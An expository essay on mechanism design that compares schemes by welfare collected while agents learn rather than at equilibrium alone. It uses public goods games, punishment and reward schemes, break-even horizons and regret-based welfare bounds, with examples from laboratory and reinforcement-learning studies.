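# Social welfare while agents are learning and at equilibrium: why the two can rank mechanisms differently

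## Two ways to score a mechanism

A mechanism is a set of rules that someone adds to an interaction to change what the participants can do or what they earn. Examples include fines, subsidies, binding contracts, mediators and public reputation scores. The participants, called agents, can be people, firms, trading programs or anything else that makes choices and earns something from them. Economists usually judge a mechanism by working out the equilibrium where behaviour will settle under the rules, then asking how well off everyone is there. At equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

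Agents rarely start at the equilibrium. They adjust their choices as they see what they earn, and the payoffs they collect in the meantime count as much as later ones. A different score therefore adds up what everyone earns from the first round onwards. The two scores can rank the same pair of mechanisms in opposite order, because a mechanism with high welfare at equilibrium may give low payoffs while agents are learning. Agents may also have to learn more than once. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) point out in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* that any change in preferences or costs can move the equilibrium, and that behaviour may then take a considerable time to reach the new one.

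### A game for four players

Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game, in which contributions to a common pool raise the group's total but cost the contributor more than they return. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a version that other laboratories have often repeated. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide, at the same time and anonymously, how many to put in. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every member, which amounts to multiplying the pool by 1.6 and sharing it equally. If player i contributes c_i and the group contributes C in total, then

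player i earns 20 − c_i + 0.4 × C,

and the four players together earn

80 + 0.6 × C.

The group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128, or 32 each, if everybody contributes everything. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* gives an example in which three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than under full cooperation, while the others earn 24 each and the group's total falls to 116. Each contributed token costs its owner a net 0.6 tokens, whatever the others do, so if players care only about their own earnings, the equilibrium is that nobody contributes. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not change this equilibrium, because the same reasoning applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first.

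People do not start at the equilibrium. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran the game with 18 groups in American university laboratories. Contributions averaged 11.04 tokens in the first round and 4.63 in the tenth. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs in a round, after subtracting every cost of running and enforcing the mechanism. The average group's welfare fell from about 106 tokens in the first round to about 91 in the tenth, still well above the equilibrium figure of 80. The learning transient is the period in which agents are still changing their behaviour in response to experience. Some agents hardly have one. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models from the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of the same game, and their contributions stayed flat or rose,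 whereas people's fall.

### Punishing, paying, and what a contribution rate hides

A designer who wants higher contributions can threaten free-riders or make cooperation pay. A punishment-based mechanism deters harmful behaviour by lowering the offender's payoff, with the loss going to nobody and often with a cost to the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues added a stage of this kind. After seeing the contributions, each player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others, and every point cost the punisher one token and the target three. The group as a whole loses four tokens per point, so with D points in a round its welfare is

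80 + 0.6 × C − 4 × D.

Each deduction point has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens, now or later, before the group recovers what the point cost. In theory, a purely selfish player would never buy one in the last round and therefore, by backward induction, would never buy one in any round. People do buy them, which is one reason the equilibrium of a mechanism depends on what its designer assumes the agents care about.

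A cooperation-based mechanism uses transfers, rewards, contracts, delegation or communication to make cooperation worthwhile. Its effect on welfare is easiest to see when an outside institution spends money on incentives. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models an institution that spends θ on each cooperator to raise their payoff by aθ. Welfare changes by (a − 1)θ per cooperator, so when a equals 1 the payment is a pure transfer with no net effect. If the institution instead spends θ to lower a defector's payoff by âθ, welfare falls by (1 + â)θ, because both the spending and the harm count as losses. More effective punishment, meaning more harm per unit spent, increases this direct loss, which shrinks only as defectors become rarer.

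One weakness of transfers is that they may not change behaviour. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes two public goods experiments with anonymous rewards. Sefton and colleagues found that rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. Vyrastekova and van Soest found that rewards worked when the recipient gained more than the giver paid, but not when they only moved money from one player to another.

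Punishment and cooperation differ by degree, and real mechanisms mix the two. A contract rewards both sides for keeping it but usually carries a penalty for breach. A fine hurts the offender, but if the proceeds go back to the group, most of the loss becomes somebody's gain. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an experiment with language-model agents, combines both in a single institution, where members can spend a token either to add one token to another member's payoff or to remove three from it.

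Contributions are easy to observe, but a mechanism that raises them can still lower earnings. In the laboratory groups of Arechar and colleagues, average contributions rose from 8.30 tokens without punishment to 16.26 with it. Average earnings per person per round were 22.64 with punishment, compared with 24.98 without it, as calculated from the payoff rule. Contributions of 16.26 would have produced earnings of 29.76 without any deductions, so punishment reduced earnings by about seven tokens per person per round, more than the gain from higher contributions. In the same experiment run online, where people punished less often, contributions rose from 12.52 to 17.15 and earnings fell only from 27.51 to 26.91. All groups played the rounds without punishment first, so experience and the fresh start may account for part of the change in behaviour. The gap between contributions and earnings follows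 from the payoff calculation and does not depend on the order.

The gap can persist after behaviour has settled. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) computed long-run averages for a simulated population of 50 agents who imitate one another's successful strategies. When an institution removed three units from defectors for each unit it spent, welfare peaked at a penalty that left cooperation at roughly 80%. Harsher penalties increased cooperation further but reduced welfare.

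### Welfare along the way

Write W(t) for social welfare in round t. Over T rounds,

average welfare = [W(1) + W(2) + … + W(T)] / T.

Equilibrium welfare, W*, is the welfare per round that a mechanism yields at its equilibrium. The transient loss is the shortfall from that figure, added up over the rounds played so far:

L(T) = [W* − W(1)] + [W* − W(2)] + … + [W* − W(T)].

The W* terms on the right add up to T × W*, so the welfare that agents have actually collected is T × W* − L(T). Dividing by T gives

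average welfare = W* − L(T)/T.

If the loss stops growing at 300 tokens, it lowers the average by 30 tokens a round over ten rounds and by 3 over a hundred. Judging a mechanism by W* alone amounts to assuming that T is very large.

The loss can also be negative. In the laboratory groups without punishment, contributions averaged 8.30, which gives average welfare of 99.9 tokens a round. The equilibrium value is 80, so L(10) is about −199. Those groups did better while learning than they would have done at the equilibrium they were drifting towards, so a mechanism that only slowed the drift would have helped them.

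Now take two mechanisms, A and B, where A has the higher equilibrium welfare. Let their transient losses level off at L_A and L_B. Once both have levelled off, A has produced more total welfare if

T × W*_A − L_A > T × W*_B − L_B,

that is, if

T > (L_A − L_B) / (W*_A − W*_B).

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon, the number of rounds after which the mechanism with the higher equilibrium welfare has also produced more total welfare. If A settles 8 tokens a round higher but loses 320 more tokens on the way to equilibrium, it needs 40 rounds to catch up. With an advantage of only 2 tokens a round, it would need 160. When the two equilibria are close, a small error in either one can change the horizon a lot. If A has both the higher equilibrium and the smaller loss, it ranks higher on both total and equilibrium welfare once both mechanisms have settled. The formula assumes that the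 horizon falls after both losses have levelled off. Otherwise, one has to compare the running totals round by round.

Experiments with peer punishment show this pattern. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that group earnings are often lower when players can punish each other, but tend to rise during the experiment as cooperation grows and less punishment is needed. Most of these experiments are short. When Gächter and colleagues (2008) let fixed groups play for 50 rounds, punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. A ten-round experiment and a fifty-round experiment can therefore correctly rank the same two sets of rules differently.

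Simple averages treat the first round and the last alike. Discounting gives early rounds more weight. Multiply welfare in round t by γ^(t−1), where γ lies between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the weights add up to one over an endless future. The score becomes

discounted average = W* − (1 − γ) × (discounted transient loss).

Here 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T. With γ = 0.95 it equals 20 rounds, and the first ten rounds carry 40% of the total weight, so the transient still affects the score even over an infinite horizon. A 5% chance that the interaction ends after each round gives the same weights, so even a patient designer may have reason to discount. Changing conditions have a similar effect. If the equilibrium moves every 50 rounds and each move starts a new transient with the same loss L, average welfare stays L/50 below W* however long the interaction lasts.

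### Learning that settles, and learning that does not

The break-even formula requires total losses to level off. They do when behaviour converges to the equilibrium that yields W* quickly enough for the shortfalls to have a finite sum. The welfare lost during learning is then a one-off loss, so putting more weight on later welfare favours the mechanism with the better equilibrium.

Behaviour may instead cycle or wander without settling. If welfare then averages less than W*, the loss grows in proportion to T, and L(T)/T approaches a fixed gap. Agents who cycle can also do better than the equilibrium, in which case the gap has the opposite sign. Comparing equilibria doesn't help here because agents never reach them, so the long-run average welfare along the actual path has to replace W*. Van Essen and colleagues found this with Walker's tax scheme, whose equilibrium is fully efficient. Over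 40 rounds their groups showed no sign of converging to it, and in the last 20 they obtained about a quarter of the attainable surplus.

Agents may also settle on a worse equilibrium than the designer intended. Many mechanisms have several equilibria, and a single figure for W* doesn't show which one was chosen. If total loss is measured against the best equilibrium, it keeps growing even after behaviour is steady, whereas if it is measured against the equilibrium the agents reached, it levels off and the shortfall appears only in W*. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical example. When an institution rewarded those who punish defectors, a population made up entirely of punishers was stable, but so was one made up entirely of defectors, and the starting mix determined which emerged.

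Multiple equilibria may also explain the spread that Herrmann and colleagues found among students in 16 cities. Under identical punishment rules, contributions held steady or rose, but they averaged 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative group of participants and 90% in the most cooperative. Before any deduction for punishment, welfare was therefore about 94 tokens a round in the former and 123 in the latter. Ten rounds cannot prove that either group was at an equilibrium, and differences in the social norms participants brought with them could also explain the result. The consequence for a designer is much the same under either explanation, because the rules alone did not determine welfare.

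### Where the learning takes place

How much the transient should count depends on who bears it. When agents learn in deployment, early losses fall on the people and firms they deal with, so the score should include L(T) in full. When agents learn in a simulator and their developer then deploys them with their behaviour fixed, the bad rounds only use computing time, so the score should measure the welfare that the final behaviour produces.

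Even then, welfare during simulated learning can matter indirectly. An early period of low welfare in the simulator may lead agents to the worse of two equilibria, which they will then carry into use. If the real setting differs from the simulated one and the agents keep adapting, they go through a new learning period in which the losses are real. Simulated losses can also be used to forecast real ones. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for sharing a common pool against simulated participants who were themselves learning, and scored it on the participants' welfare summed over all their learning steps. They then tested the rule on groups of people over ten rounds, where it outperformed the standard sharing rules used for comparison. Bad rounds in the simulator harmed nobody, but the score had to include them because real people would have to live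 through any bad rounds under the rule.

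## Why threats cost nothing at equilibrium and a great deal before it

In the four-player public goods game, full cooperation earns the group 128 tokens a round whether the sanction for free-riding is mild or ruinous. Once everybody contributes, nobody is sanctioned, so severity makes no difference to welfare at equilibrium. While agents are still learning, each act of free-riding brings a sanction, and a harsher sanction lowers welfare more.

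### A threat that nobody carries out

Suppose that the four players meet round after round with no known last round, and that each follows a rule called grim trigger: contribute all 20 tokens as long as everyone has always done so, and contribute nothing for ever once anyone has fallen short. Following the rule earns each player 32 tokens a round. A player who free-rides earns 44 tokens once and 20 in every later round. If a token in the next round is worth γ tokens now, free-riding does not pay when

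32 ≥ (1 − γ) × 44 + γ × 20,

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. Players who are at least that patient all contribute, and the group earns 128 tokens in every round.

Now suppose the group could hold a free-rider down to 10 tokens a round instead of 20. This harsher threat would lower the threshold for γ to about 0.35, making cooperation an equilibrium for less patient players too, but it wouldn't change welfare at that equilibrium, which would stay at 128.

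*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the general result that any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be the average outcome of an equilibrium, if the game repeats forever and players discount the future little enough. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when that player responds as well as possible. In the proof, everyone plays the actions that produce the chosen payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever, and the resulting loss outweighs any one-off gain.

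Such a threat is credible only if the others would want to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Friedman with a simple solution, in which players return to the equilibrium of the one-shot game after a deviation. Grim trigger does this in the public goods game, where nobody gains by contributing alone after the others have stopped. In other proofs, players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain, and they also punish anyone who fails to take part in the punishment.

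In the public goods game the minimax payoff is 20 tokens, so the theorem allows equilibria with welfare anywhere from just above 80 up to 128, and universal free-riding remains an equilibrium. The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learners will reach it. It also can't distinguish between mechanisms that support the same equilibrium payoffs, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support the same cooperative payoffs at equilibrium.

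### Learners have to meet the sanction

The players in these proofs know what would follow a deviation. A learner has to find out, and often does so by free-riding. Take an illustrative player whose past experience is that free-riding earns 12 tokens more than contributing. A new rule then costs every free-rider 15 tokens, which makes free-riding 3 tokens worse. If the player moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, then after k sanctioned rounds it stands at

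−3 + 15 × 0.9^k,

which first falls below zero at k = 16. Contributing is the better choice from the first round, but the player needs 16 sanctions to discover it. A player who starts out contributing has no experience of the sanction either, and may try free-riding later to see what it earns. Agents that can read the rule and believe it may need far fewer lessons.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observed that a promise costs its maker something when it works, whereas a threat costs something when it fails. An oversized threat that always works is merely superfluous. Schelling then allowed for failure. Suppose compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and 0 to the target, while unpunished defiance is worth 0 to the threatener and 1 to the target. Punishment leaves the target with −X and the threatener with −Y. The threatener punishes defiance with probability π, and with probability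 P the target defies the threat regardless, perhaps because the message never got through. The threat deters everyone else if π is above 1/(1 + X), and the threatener can then expect

1 − P − P × π × Y.

Severity beyond the minimum only makes the last term larger. With X = 3 and Y = 4, the smallest effective threat has π just above 1/4. If one target in ten is beyond deterrence, that threat is worth about 0.8 to the threatener, while a threat of certain punishment is worth 0.5. If half the targets are beyond deterrence, the small threat is worth nothing and the threat of certain punishment loses 1.5. In a population of learners, P starts high and falls with experience, so a threat that is worth making in the long run can leave the threatener worse off at the start.

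Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, simulated groups of five agents that learned by trial and error in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. In some groups the two players could punish each other, and in others randomly chosen outsiders decided whether to punish them. Players who could punish each other directly often punished cooperators at first. Defection stayed common until about episode 350 of 2,000, and total reward declined. Cooperation then spread quickly, and by about episode 475 these groups punished less than any others. Outsiders were less likely to punish cooperators at the start, and their groups earned the highest total reward until episode 412. By the end of training, direct punishment had overtaken outsider punishment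 in reward despite producing slightly less cooperation, because outsiders never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. These are rewards per episode, so direct punishment must have taken even longer to catch up in accumulated reward.

The reward figures make both mechanisms look better than they are. Punishing took 10 units from the punisher and 3 from the target, but the simulation gave punishers a bonus of 12 units if the target had defected. Punishing a defector therefore lowered the group's total by only 1 unit. If the group had to fund the bonus, it would lose 13. With a bonus of 7, which left the punisher with a net loss of 3 units, agents did not learn to punish and no group settled on cooperation. The folk theorem requires only that punishers want to punish, but these agents had to learn that punishing increased their reward.

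An unused threat still deters agents at a textbook equilibrium, but learners who never see it carried out have little to learn from. As defectors became rare under direct punishment, so did punishment, and the remaining defectors had less reason to change. In groups that could not choose their partners, small waves of defection and punishment continued after episode 750.

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, tried to adapt the folk theorem's threats to agents that are still learning. Their agent tolerates a counterpart that plays badly, as long as its actions fit a learning process aimed at the highest joint reward. When a statistical test rejects that fit, the agent spends one episode trying to minimise the counterpart's reward. Against an opponent designed to evade the test, play still converged to cooperation, apparently because the opponent came to expect punishment.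 But the test can raise false alarms, and the underlying equilibrium concept gives no weight to any finite learning period, however bad, because each learning algorithm's score is its long-run average reward.

### Two schemes compared round by round

An example shows how much the early rounds can matter. Its figures are invented, apart from the rules of the four-player game. Half of the players free-ride at first, and free-riding falls by 10% a round. In round t, counting from 0, the group has 2 × 0.9^t free-riders on average, and its welfare without sanctions would be 128 − 24 × 0.9^t.

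Under scheme A, each free-rider receives five deduction points, which cost the free-rider 15 tokens and the punishers 5. Five is the smallest whole number of points that outweighs the 12-token gain from free-riding. Under scheme B, each free-rider pays the same 15 tokens as a fine to the other players, and the scheme costs the group 8 tokens a round to run. Welfare in round t is then

scheme A: 128 − 64 × 0.9^t

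scheme B: 120 − 24 × 0.9^t.

| Round | A, this round | B, this round | A, total so far | B, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 64 | 96 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 104.3 | 378 | 502 |
| 10 | 103.2 | 110.7 | 863 | 1,044 |
| 17 | 116.1 | 115.6 | 1,643 | 1,840 |
| 50 | 127.6 | 119.9 | 5,763 | 5,761 |

Scheme A starts at 64 tokens, below the 80 of universal free-riding, and needs seven rounds to make up the shortfall. Its per-round welfare overtakes B's in the 17th round, but by then its cumulative welfare is almost 200 tokens behind, and it catches up only after 50 rounds. The break-even formula gives the same answer. The difference in transient losses, divided by the difference between the equilibria, is (640 − 240) / 8 = 50 rounds.

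A leads in the long run because of B's 8-token running cost. If B cost nothing to run, it would do better in every round and both would approach 128. The example also assumes that players in scheme A monitor one another for free, which may be optimistic outside a laboratory where a screen displays every contribution.

### When exploration never stops

Learning programs often keep trying actions at random so that they can notice changes. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), the exploration rate during training falls from 0.3 to 0.01 over the first 160 episodes and then stays there. People also make mistakes, and newcomers arrive without knowing the rules. The threat then has to be carried out repeatedly, and the resulting losses reduce long-run welfare.

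Suppose that a share e of the players free-rides in every round, however long the game lasts. Long-run welfare becomes

scheme A: 128 − 128e

scheme B: 120 − 48e.

A and B are equal at e = 0.1, where both yield 115.2 tokens, and B is better at any higher share. A smaller share still delays the point at which A catches up. At e = 0.05, A's long-run lead shrinks from 8 tokens to 4, and A takes 90 rounds to break even instead of 50. An agent that has two actions and explores at a rate of 0.01 free-rides by accident in only 0.5% of rounds, which hardly affects the comparison. At an exploration rate of 0.2, accidents alone raise free-riding to 10% of rounds, and A's lead disappears.

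Grim trigger is much more fragile. If half of the players free-ride in the first round, cooperation ends and the group earns 80 tokens a round from then on. Even when all four contribute at first, a 1% chance that each player slips in any given round means the first slip comes after about 25 rounds on average, and cooperation never resumes. Occasional mistakes therefore lower the rule's long-run average welfare from 128 at equilibrium to 80. Rules that resume cooperation after a limited punishment avoid this collapse, but the punishment must still be severe enough to remove the gain from free-riding.

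### Severity against speed

Harsher sanctions can reduce the total loss if they make players learn faster. For the illustrative player who needed 16 sanctions of five points, doubling the sanction to ten points cuts the number needed to five. The player then receives 50 points of sanctions instead of 80, and the direct cost to the group falls from 320 tokens to 200. Harsher sanctions stop producing savings once a single sanction is enough, or when something other than severity limits how fast players adjust.

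The same trade-off applies to scheme A. If the sanction is ten points instead of five, each act of free-riding costs the group 52 tokens instead of 32, counting the missing contribution. If free-riding still shrinks by only 10% a round, the transient loss grows from 640 to 1,040 tokens, and A needs 100 rounds to catch up with B. If it shrinks by 20% a round, the loss falls to 520 and A catches up after 36. Doubling the sanction reduces the loss only if free-riding then shrinks by more than about 16% a round. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly agents respond, which equilibrium analysis does not show.

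In some settings, slightly harsher punishment also changes where learners end up. In one set of simulations in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperation among reinforcement learners died out at punishment intensities of 0.60 to 0.62. At 0.63 to 0.65, it declined at first, then recovered and settled at a high level. Near such a threshold, a slightly harsher sanction can be worth a large transient loss. The study's averages don't show the size of that loss because they leave out at least the first ten million steps of each run.

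Early punishment lowers welfare at first, but it may also make later compliance more reliable. The simulated agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) gathered berries, some of them taboo, and could punish one another for eating the taboo ones. Successful punishment rose steeply before it declined. Agents in an environment with twice as many taboo berries ate more of them and punished more at first, but later they ate fewer than agents with less early exposure.

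Learners may respond very differently to frequent, mild sanctions than to rare, severe ones. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed that if offenders are neutral towards risk, society can save on policing by catching very few of them and punishing those few heavily. A certain fine of 15 tokens and a one-in-ten chance of a 150-token fine have the same expected cost. But someone who learns only from experience and free-rides for ten rounds has a 35% chance of never receiving the rare fine. Becker cites evidence that crime responds more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and attributes this to offenders' taste for risk. Slow learning from rare events could produce a similar pattern.

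When contributors are sometimes punished by mistake, severe punishment lowers welfare even if everybody contributes. Suppose that in each round a contributor has a probability m of wrongly receiving the five points. Equilibrium welfare under scheme A is then 128 − 80m. Mistaken fines under B only move tokens between players, so A's lead over B disappears at m = 0.1. In both schemes, mistakes also weaken the incentive to contribute. Free-riding now adds only 15 × (1 − m) tokens to a player's expected penalty, which no longer exceeds the 12-token gain once m reaches 0.2. A harsher sanction restores the incentive but makes each mistake more harmful, a dilemma that experimenters have studied by letting people punish under noisy monitoring. Schelling compared the problem to a watchdog that bites innocent passers-by more often the readier it is to bite trespassers. If that readiness can be adjusted,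 the best setting is again the lowest one that deters trespassers.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an institution that punishes defectors in a population of imitators. When players reliably copy whatever earns more, the best sanction is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the gain from defecting. A sanction above zero was usually worthwhile only when the benefit of cooperation was many times its cost (25 times in their illustration). Their score adds up welfare over the mixed states that a population passes through before everyone cooperates or everyone defects, so it measures the transition and leaves out the settled state, where an unused threat would not reduce welfare. Because the score is a sum rather than an average, it can also rise when the population stays mixed for longer, which favours sanctions that make the two strategies about equally profitable.

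### When a fine is a loss

Becker distinguishes the offender's loss from society's loss. If a punishment makes the offender lose f, society loses b × f. A fine is a transfer, so b is about zero, apart from the cost of collection. For imprisonment and most other punishments, b is above 1 because the offender suffers and others also pay for guards and buildings. In scheme A, the free-rider loses 15 tokens and the group loses 20, so b is 4/3. In scheme B, b is 0 for the fine, and the running cost has to be counted separately.

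Changing where the 15 tokens go would remove most of A's disadvantage. Suppose punishers still pay 5 tokens to sanction a free-rider, but the free-rider's 15 tokens go to the other players. Welfare becomes 128 − 34 × 0.9^t. The group starts at 94 tokens instead of 64, and its total passes that of scheme B after 6 rounds instead of 50. The free-rider's penalty is the same, so nothing in this model would slow learning. Because b is zero for a fine, scheme B could also use a larger fine to speed up learning without any direct loss of welfare.

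Whether a fine counts as a transfer depends partly on whose welfare is being measured. If the proceeds leave the group, its members lose the whole amount even though society does not. Effort spent dodging, disputing or collecting fines is a loss for everyone. Players who share in the proceeds may also have a motive to accuse contributors falsely. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* treats a toll as a pure transfer, because agents learn from their payoffs after the toll while the welfare score uses the original payoffs. The toll raised welfare in all ten runs for every pair of learning rates in the sweep. This accounting is correct if the revenue returns to the agents at no cost, but any collection cost would have to be subtracted from the gain. The score also does not measure welfare during training, because it comes from policies tested after learning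 had stopped.

### When cooperation is the expensive option

Unlike threats, rewards cost more as they succeed. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) point out in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* that an authority can reuse a threat whenever people comply, but must pay a reward each time. Suppose a bonus of 13 tokens for each contributor replaces the 15-token fine, and the players fund it through a flat levy. Two players receive it at first and all four do at full cooperation, so the amount changing hands doubles from 26 to 52 tokens a round. If a tenth of the money is lost in transfer, the group at full cooperation loses 5.2 tokens a round for as long as the scheme lasts. With fines, the amount changing hands falls from 30 tokens towards zero as cooperation spreads.

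This gives threats an advantage in long, stable interactions where agents already understand the rules and mistakes are rare. That advantage weakens when the authority cannot easily say what each person ought to do. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, argue that rewards can be superior in that case, even though an authority does not expect to have to carry out its threats.

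Cooperation-based schemes can also take longer to learn. Agents may have to discover which contracts to offer, which to accept and whom to trust before they see any benefit. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that letting agents choose partners by reputation slightly slowed the spread of cooperation in groups with third-party punishment, possibly because agents had more to learn. In the example of schemes A and B, if free-riding shrinks by only 2% a round under B but still by 10% under A, B's transient loss rises from 240 tokens to 1,200. B still starts 32 tokens ahead, but A's total now overtakes B's after 21 rounds instead of 50.

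## What theory guarantees about welfare during learning

The comparison of schemes A and B assumed a speed at which free-riding shrinks. Designers rarely know that speed, and may be able to say only that the agents learn tolerably well from experience. Regret puts a number on this. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned, in hindsight, by playing its best single action in every round, with everyone else's moves unchanged:

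R_i(T) = (what i's best fixed action would have earned over T rounds) − (what i earned).

An agent is a no-regret learner if R_i(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Some simple rules achieve this against any opponents, with regret that grows no faster than the square root of T. Two examples are multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the better it would have done so far, and regret matching, which some simulations of mechanisms use for their agents.

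### A floor under average welfare

The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the four-player public goods game without sanctions, it is 128/80, or 1.6. Early bounds on this ratio applied to agents already at equilibrium. Tim Roughgarden then observed that many of the proofs rely on the same property, which he called smoothness, and that bounds proved this way also hold for no-regret learners.

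Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, give the definition for payoffs. Let OPT be the best possible welfare and s* a set of actions that achieves it. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ > 0 and μ > −1, if every set of actions s satisfies

sum over agents of u_i(s*_i, others as in s) ≥ λ × OPT − μ × W(s).

The left-hand side is the sum of what each agent would earn if it alone switched to its part in the optimum and the others stayed as they were. The condition requires this sum to be large whenever welfare is low, so that at least one agent has a reason to switch.

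The floor for learners follows in a few lines. Agent i's part in the optimum is a fixed action, so i's earnings can fall short of what that action would have earned by at most R_i(T). Adding up over all agents, with R(T) for their total regret, gives

W(1) + … + W(T) ≥ [sum over rounds and agents of u_i(s*_i, others as in round t)] − R(T).

Smoothness applies in every round, so

W(1) + … + W(T) ≥ λ × T × OPT − μ × [W(1) + … + W(T)] − R(T).

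Moving the welfare terms to the left and dividing by (1 + μ)T gives

average welfare ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × OPT − R(T)/[(1 + μ)T].

At an equilibrium no agent has regret, so the last term is zero and the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ. While agents are still learning, the last term limits how far the guarantee can fall below its equilibrium level.

Suppose that λ = μ = 1, that OPT is 5, and that each of ten agents has regret √(T ln 10), a typical size for ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. The floor is then 2.5 − 5√(ln 10 / T), which is about 0.10 after 10 rounds, 1.74 after 100 and 2.42 after 10,000. The derivation does not require behaviour to settle, so the floor also holds for agents who cycle forever.

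### Why the floor cannot rank mechanisms

A mechanism with guaranteed welfare of at least 2.42 may yield anything from 2.42 to 5, so another mechanism with a lower guarantee may outperform it. The regret term is also a worst-case bound, so an agent that settles in 5 rounds and one that takes 500 can both satisfy it.

Schemes A and B show that the same amount of regret can mean different welfare losses. Free-riding leaves a player 3 tokens worse off under either scheme, so each instance adds 3 tokens of regret. It reduces the group's welfare by 32 tokens under A and 12 under B, or about 10.7 and 4 tokens per token of regret. In the earlier example, players free-rode 20 times in all, which produced 60 tokens of regret and transient losses of 640 tokens under A and 240 under B. A mechanism's rules determine how much welfare is lost per token of regret, but the amount of regret depends on the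 learners.

The worst cases behind the floor may also be unlikely. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) examined standard congestion games in which the worst equilibrium exactly meets the theoretical bound. They proved that these equilibria are unstable, so learners who start almost anywhere else move away from them. They also point out that adding the same constant to everyone's costs changes the price of anarchy but not anyone's incentives. In the public goods game, giving each player another 20 tokens a round lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 1.3 without changing any decisions.

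Low regret does not imply high welfare either. In the public goods game without sanctions, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to its owner's regret and 0.6 to the group's welfare, so total welfare over T rounds is exactly 80T + R(T), where R(T) is the group's total regret. The laboratory groups without punishment earned 199 tokens more than they would have at equilibrium, so their total regret was also 199 tokens, and they would have earned less with lower regret.

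Regret also does not account for retaliation, because it is calculated with the other agents' moves held fixed. When grim trigger sustains full cooperation, the 12 tokens a player could have gained by free-riding count as regret in every round, so no-regret learners cannot keep full cooperation going. The welfare floor is therefore most useful for mechanisms that change payoffs within the round, such as fines and subsidies, and of little use for those that rely on threats about future rounds.

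### Learners that beat the equilibrium

Learners sometimes earn far more than equilibrium analysis predicts. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies a game in which three players in a ring each choose heads or tails. A player earns nothing for matching the previous player, 1 for playing heads against tails, and M for playing tails against heads. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and total welfare is 3M/(M + 1). The best possible welfare is M + 1, reached whenever two players match and the third differs.

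With M = 7, equilibrium welfare is about 2.6 and the optimum is 8. In about two-thirds of equilibrium rounds, all three players choose tails and earn nothing. If they tossed fair coins instead, welfare would average 6.

Kleinberg and colleagues analysed this game under replicator dynamics, a model of adaptation in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Play keeps cycling through the six outcomes in which exactly two players match, and welfare approaches the optimum. The proof requires that M be at least 7 and that the players not start with identical strategies, since identical players stay identical and converge to the equilibrium. Welfare rises whenever it is at or below its equilibrium level, and once above that level it stays above it.

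Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved a more general result for games in which each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours. If average regret tends to zero and the agents' time-averaged strategies converge to an equilibrium, long-run average welfare is at least as high as welfare at that equilibrium. The proof compares each agent's payoff with what it would have earned by playing its own average strategy throughout. A no-regret agent eventually does at least as well as this, and in these games the hypothetical payoffs add up to the welfare the agents would get if they all played their average strategies. The guarantee covers only the group's long-run welfare, so welfare may be lower than at the equilibrium at first, and an individual agent may do worse throughout.

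More exploration can help learning agents settle into stable behaviour but reduce their welfare. Hussain and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, converges in any game if agents explore enough, though games with more players require more exploration. In 35 randomly generated games, average welfare generally fell as exploration rose and behaviour became more stable.

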